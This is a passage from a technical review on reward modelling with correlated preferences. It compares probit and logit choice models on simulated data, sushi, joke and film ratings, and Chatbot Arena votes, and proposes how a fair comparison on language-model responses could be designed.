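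| Annotators | Comparisons each | $R$ | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100 | 0.91 | 0.25 |
| 200 | 10 | 0.51 | 0.14 |
| 643 | 4 | 0.30 | 0.13 |

The first two rows each use 2,000 comparisons in total, and the last uses about 2,600. For a fixed total, about ten comparisons per person gives the smallest error under these assumptions. Serving a particular person well takes more comparisons from that person.

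The choice of responses matters as much as the number of people. A comparison helps estimate someone's weight on detail only if the two responses differ in detail. Two samples from the same language model often differ by as little as 0.3 units, and the developer then needs about nine times as many comparisons as with a one-unit difference to get the same precision.

Community Alignment, a dataset of almost 200,000 comparisons released in 2025, addresses this problem. The researchers surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and found that people's preferences varied much more than the responses of 21 language models. They concluded that ordinary candidate responses are too alike to reveal how people differ, even on major dimensions of cultural values. When they prompted a model to write deliberately dissimilar candidates, a method they call negatively correlated sampling, alignment methods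 learned varied preferences significantly better.

Dissimilar candidates also reduce vote splitting, but annotators then never compare close variants. This leaves the reward model with little evidence about small improvements, which is a problem because a language model in training produces mostly close variants. A developer could use menus of dissimilar candidates to learn how tastes vary, and ordinary pairs to learn which of two similar answers is better. The developer should still record who annotated each pair, so that one model can be fitted to both kinds of data.

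## What a correlated model gains in prediction and use

A developer can use a fitted model to predict what a particular person will like, to pick several responses to show together, or to pick one response for everybody. Correlation matters a lot for some of these uses and hardly at all for others. Most published evidence is about predicting individual choices.

### What one choice reveals about the next

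Suppose someone preferred a concise answer to a detailed one on a history question, and the developer wants to predict which kind they would prefer on a cooking question. The utilities of all four answers have mean 0 and variance 1. The two concise answers' utilities have a correlation of 0.5, as do the two detailed answers' utilities, and the utilities of concise answers are independent of those of detailed ones.

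In a probit model, someone who prefers response $i$ to response $j$ has an expected utility for response $k$ of

$$E[U_k \mid U_i > U_j] = \mu_k + \frac{\Sigma_{ki} - \Sigma_{kj}}{\sigma_{ij}} \cdot \frac{\phi(a)}{\Phi(a)}, \qquad a = \frac{\mu_i - \mu_j}{\sigma_{ij}},$$

where $\sigma_{ij}$ is the spread of $U_i - U_j$ and $\phi$ is the standard normal density. The last fraction measures how surprising the choice was. It is 0.80 for a choice that half of people make, 0.29 for one that 84% make and 1.53 for one that only 16% make.

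In the example, the expected utility of the concise cooking answer rises by 0.28 and that of the detailed one falls by 0.28. The probability that this person prefers the concise answer rises from 50% to 67%. If they also chose the concise answer on a second topic with the same correlations, the probability would be 75%, and after four such choices it would be 83%. A logit model's prediction would stay at 50% however often they chose the concise answer.

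### Simulated people

Cherapanamjeri and colleagues measured this kind of prediction in the simulations described earlier. Each model was given a person's ranking of four options and predicted which of two others the person would prefer. Besides the logit and the two probits, they tested matrix completion, a method from recommender systems that learns a list of numbers for every user and every option and combines the two lists to predict ratings.

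The earlier results from these simulations used random covariances. The table, which gives median accuracies, adds the most extreme case, where every correlation is 1 or −1, and a case with no correlation.

| Simulated utilities | Logit | Matrix completion | Probit from pairs | Probit from triples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal means, correlations of ±1 | 50% | 78% | 50% | 79% |
| Random means, correlations of ±1 | 79% | 95% | 95% | 95% |
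| Random means, independent, unequal variances | 72% | 71% | 70% | 70% |

In the first row, the options fall into two groups, and anyone who likes one group dislikes the other just as much. If each group has four options, 16 of the 28 pairs contain one option from each, and a ranking of four other options always shows which group the person prefers. The other 12 pairs contain options of equal utility, so any prediction is right half the time. The best possible accuracy is then $16/28 + 6/28$, or 78.6%. The probit fitted to triples therefore seems to have learned all it could, while the one fitted to pairs learned nothing.

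The success of pairs in the second row is a special case. When two options from the same camp have different means, their utilities differ by the same amount for everybody, so the vote between them is unanimous, while votes between camps are split. Unlinked pairs therefore reveal the camps directly. The theorem on pairs also does not cover perfect correlations.

In the third row there is no correlation to find, and both probits lose points to the logit.

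### Films, jokes and sushi

On data from real people, the advantage nearly disappears. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues used a survey of sushi preferences, joke ratings, and film ratings from Netflix and MovieLens. They fitted the models to 90% of the users and tested them on the rest. They also varied the features and the minimum number of ratings per film, which gave 16 comparisons, five of which are in the table.

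| Data | Logit | Matrix completion | Probit from pairs | Probit from triples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi, everyone ranked all ten kinds | 66% | 67% | 65% | 68% |
| Sushi, people ranked only some kinds | 67% | 68% | 66% | 67% |
| Jokes | 61% | 61% | 59% | 61% |
| Netflix, films with at least 100,000 ratings | 62% | 61% | 59% | 62% |
| MovieLens, films with at least 1,000 ratings | 62% | 60% | 60% | 61% |

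The probit fitted to triples had a higher median accuracy than the logit in one of the 16 cases, by two points, and a lower one in another, by one point. In the other 14, the two models' median accuracies were equal to the nearest point. The probit fitted to pairs was one to five points worse than the logit in all 16.

The paper reports a "great improvement" from triples over pairs, which is accurate for the two probits. But a developer would otherwise use the logit, and the paper calls the improvement over the logit "modest", which overstates the gain except in the data on ten kinds of sushi.

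Cherapanamjeri and colleagues attribute the small gain to strong mean effects, meaning that some options are more popular overall. Popularity can hide correlation because accuracy changes only when a prediction flips. Suppose 84% of people prefer film A to film B, people are evenly split between films C and D, and the utility difference A − B has a correlation of 0.5 with the difference C − D. Learning that someone prefers C raises the probability that they prefer A to 94%, and learning that they prefer D lowers it to 75%. The best guess is A in both cases, so accuracy stays at 84%, although the probabilities are more informative.

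But this can't be the whole explanation, because the logit was right only 57% to 67% of the time. The typical vote was therefore nearer to 60–40 than to 84–16, so many predictions could have flipped. Noise probably matters too. Many people give two films the same number of stars, and the researchers put such ties in random order. If 30% of test pairs were ties, no method could exceed 85% accuracy, and a gain of four points on the remaining pairs would appear as 2.8 points overall. People also choose which films to watch, so someone who hates romantic comedies may never reveal it in their ratings.

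The sushi rankings have neither problem when everyone ranks every kind, and the gain appeared there. Even so, the correlated model's 68% accuracy may be close to the limit. The researchers also made predictions by counting preferences among the training users, without a choice model, and this reached 68% too. With only ten options and complete rankings, such a count should predict about as well as any method can from four ranked options. In the other sushi data, where different people ranked different kinds, counting was no better than guessing, so a developer would need a model.

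The setup in six of the film comparisons is the closest to a reward model. In these, the researchers used a small language model, Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, to embed information about each film, and a linear network computed the means and covariances from the embeddings. The probit fitted to triples tied with the logit in all six. None of the experiments used responses written by a language model.

The learned correlations look sensible on the Netflix data, such as those between the two *Kill Bill* films (0.57) and between *Memento* and *Pearl Harbor* (−0.41). On MovieLens, the highest correlations include stranger pairs, such as *GoldenEye* with *Father of the Bride Part II* (0.61) and *Little Women* with *City Slickers II* (0.59). A few plausible pairs are therefore weak evidence that a covariance matrix is right.

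### Several responses at once

Some products show a user several drafts, as in the earlier example of replies suggested to a customer-service agent. If the user takes the best one, the value of the set is the expected maximum utility, $E[\max_i U_i]$, which depends on how the drafts' utilities are correlated.

Take two responses with mean utility 0 and variance 1. The larger of two numbers is their average plus half the distance between them. The average contributes nothing here, and the distance between two normal utilities with correlation $\rho$ averages $2\sqrt{(1-\rho)/\pi}$. The expected maximum is half of that:

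$$E[\max(U_1, U_2)] = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{\pi}} .$$

One response alone is worth 0, so this is what the second one adds.

| Correlation with the first response | Gain from adding the second |
|---|---|
| −1 | 0.80 |
| 0 | 0.56 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 |
| 0.95 | 0.13 |
| 1 | 0 |

A near-duplicate adds less than a quarter as much as an independent response. A logit model can't represent this difference because it assigns a gain of $\log 2$, or 0.54 standard deviations of its Gumbel noise, to any equally good addition, even an exact copy.

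So a response that is worse on average can be worth including. An independent response adds more than the near-duplicate unless its mean is at least 1.36 lower. Divisive responses are also useful in sets. One with a mean of −0.5 and a variance of 3, independent of the first, adds 0.57. Many users will dislike it, but they can choose the other response.

This use also avoids the ambiguity about individual correlations. Raising all of a person's utilities by the same amount raises the highest utility in every set by that amount, so the comparison between sets doesn't change.

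Cherapanamjeri and colleagues tried this on the ten kinds of sushi. They used each fitted model to choose the menus of one, two and three items with the highest expected maximum.

| Model | Best single item | Best two items |
|---|---|---|
| Logit | Toro | Toro and maguro |
| Probit from pairs | Toro | Anago (eel) and toro |
| Probit from triples | Toro | Uni (sea urchin) and maguro |

The last item on the probit's menu could be either tuna or fatty tuna, because the paper translates maguro as "tuna" in the logit's menu but as "fatty tuna" in the probit's. Fatty tuna is toro, and the paper's chart of the fitted model lists the two separately. The reasoning is the same either way, because opinions about sea urchin vary widely and its utility is negatively correlated with that of both kinds of tuna. Someone who dislikes one kind of tuna is likely to dislike the other, but quite likely to enjoy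 sea urchin.

For menus of two and three, more people in the test group found their favourite sushi on the menu chosen using the probit fitted to triples. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't the same as welfare, since some people may hardly mind getting their second choice. Also, because there are only 45 possible menus of two, one could use complete rankings to count how many people each menu would please. Still, the experiment shows a practical difference between the models that one would hardly expect from the accuracy figures of 66% and 68%.

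### One response for everyone

If the language model writes a single response and the developer wants to maximize average utility, only the mean utilities matter. Modeling the covariance can then help only by correcting errors in the estimated means.

In the running example, Bradley-Terry ranks the near-duplicate A′ above the independent response B, although A′ has a mean utility of 0.3 and B has a mean utility of 0.5. A language model that wrote A′ instead of B would therefore lose 0.2 in mean utility, a fifth of a standard deviation in taste. The loss would grow if B were better, but only until B's mean reached about 0.60, when Bradley-Terry would rank B above A′. With these three responses, the loss from this error can't exceed about 0.3.

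Ignoring correlation often does no harm. All the models in the sushi experiment ranked toro as the best single item, regardless of the correlations they had learned. A developer who wants one good response for the average user might see no benefit from a correlated model unless the data contain many near-duplicates with lopsided votes.

### Votes between similar chatbots

The largest test on text so far concerns chatbots instead of individual responses. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, analysed 1.8 million votes from Chatbot Arena, where people compare answers from two anonymous models. They sorted pairs of models by how closely they were related, before looking at any votes, and estimated a multiplier $k$ for each kind of pair:

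$$\log \frac{P(i \succ j)}{P(j \succ i)} = k\,(s_i - s_j),$$

where $s_i$ is the score of model $i$ and $k$ is 1 for unrelated models. Because correlation makes votes more lopsided, $k$ should exceed 1 for near-copies.

| Relation between the two models | Multiplier, ties dropped | Multiplier, ties as half wins | Implied correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Versions of one model | 1.37 | 1.19 | 0.47 |
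| Sizes of one generation | 1.26 | 1.10 | 0.37 |
| Same laboratory | 1.12 | 1.06 | 0.20 |

The last column uses the multipliers with ties dropped and assumes that unrelated models have uncorrelated utilities. In an example from Bakshi and colleagues, Llama 3 70B beat Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of their decisive votes, more than the 60.3% implied by their results against the same other models. A smaller set of votes on newer models showed a difference in the same direction.

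The effect is moderate. Related models tie more often, but in an ordinary preference dataset annotators have to pick a winner. Their choices between near-equal answers would then be close to random, as counting ties as half wins assumes. The smaller multipliers may therefore be the better guide for reward modelling.

Correcting the scores changes little. On held-out votes, the usual scores made the odds between related models about 9% too close to even. A correction with four to six parameters roughly halved this error. It also predicted the votes better, mostly because it modelled ties. When the researchers froze the correction and applied it to new releases, the gain in predicting the winner was too small to establish. The leaderboard order barely changed. This fits the running example, where A′ overtakes B only if its correlation with A exceeds about 0.90, roughly twice the highest correlation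 in the table.

Two paraphrases from one language model could well be more alike than two versions of a chatbot, so ignoring correlation might still harm reward models more than leaderboards. Bakshi and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis because Arena scores average over prompts, while a reward model scores an answer to a particular prompt.

They also tested larger menus, with language models as judges. Adding a near-copy of one answer took votes mostly from that answer, as with the red buses, and shifted the log-odds by 0.10, whereas a perfect duplicate would shift them by 0.69. Within a single prompt, the effect was even smaller and was clear for only two of the four judges. Part of the pooled effect may arise because related models are strong on the same prompts. A reward model can already account for this, since the prompt is part of its input.

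They also found that, in the newer votes, a one-standard-deviation increase in similarity of wording raised the multiplier by 12%, compared with 7% for similarity of meaning. Covariances computed from a text embedding that captures only meaning could therefore miss much of what makes votes between two answers decisive.

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tests whether language models' own choices satisfy strong stochastic transitivity. Under this condition, if at least half of choices favour $i$ over $j$, and at least half favour $j$ over $k$, the share favouring $i$ over $k$ must be at least as large as either of the other two. The paper finds significant violations in every model and dataset it tests, and concludes that no single ranking with independent, identically distributed noise can explain them.

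The paper also claims that all random utility models satisfy this condition, but models with correlated utilities can violate it. In the running example, 56% prefer B to A′ and 83% prefer A′ to A, so the condition requires at least 83% to prefer B to A, but only 64% do. Correlated utilities are therefore one possible explanation for the violations. The finding matters for developers who use language models as annotators, but it isn't evidence about people.

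### What a fair test on text would compare

No published study up to October 2026 appears to have fitted a correlated reward model to people's choices among language-model responses and compared it with Bradley-Terry at equal cost. Such a test would have to separate the benefit of the model from the benefit of the data. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues fitted their logit to pairs and their better probit to triples, so the two differed in both. A fair comparison needs at least these four versions:

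| What annotators do | What the developer fits |
|---|---|
| Compare two responses, unlinked | Bradley-Terry |
| Compare one response with each of two others, linked | A correlated model |
| Rank three responses | Bradley-Terry on all the pairs |
| Rank three responses | A correlated model |

The last two use the same answers, so any difference between them comes from the model. Comparing the second and fourth shows whether triples are better than linked pairs.

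Each version should get the same amount of annotators' time, not the same number of judgments. With the reading times assumed earlier, ranking three long responses would take about 524 seconds, compared with 419 for a pair, so the developer could collect eight rankings in the time needed for ten pairs. Two comparisons that share a response would take about as long as a ranking, since the annotator reads the same three responses.

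The held-out choices should come from new annotators and include some near-duplicates and some menus of three, where the models' predictions differ most. For each new annotator, the models should predict later choices from a few earlier ones. Accuracy is the same whether a model gives an option a probability of 84% or 94%, so the test should also score the predicted probabilities, for example by the log-likelihood of the choices.

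Detecting a gain like the one on sushi would require a fairly large test set. Suppose two models disagree on 10% of held-out choices and one is two percentage points more accurate overall. The test would need about 2,000 choices to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level, and more if each annotator supplied several.

Predicting choices well doesn't guarantee a good language model, and *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) treats the two as separate questions. Fluri, Lang and colleagues, in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, point out that a reward model can have a low error on its own data and yet produce a policy that performs far worse than the best one, because training moves the policy towards responses that the data don't cover. The developer should therefore train a language model on each reward,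 at the same KL divergence from the base model, and ask new people to compare the results.

Some researchers who change the question put to annotators already evaluate the trained model. Tang and Feng (2025), in *Beyond Pairwise*, trained three open language models on single favourites and partial rankings as well as on pairs, and report consistent improvements over competing methods, including on the public benchmarks AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard. But they used a logit model and a model of distances between rankings, neither of which learns how the utilities of different responses are correlated. Their framework also requires choice probabilities to depend on the responses only through their rewards. A covariance computed from the text would break that condition, because a pair of near-duplicates and a pair of unrelated responses can have the same rewards but different choice probabilities.

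If the finished product shows several drafts, evaluators should see several too. The test would then count how many evaluators find at least one draft they like, the measure on which the expected maximum predicts the largest gain from a correlated model.
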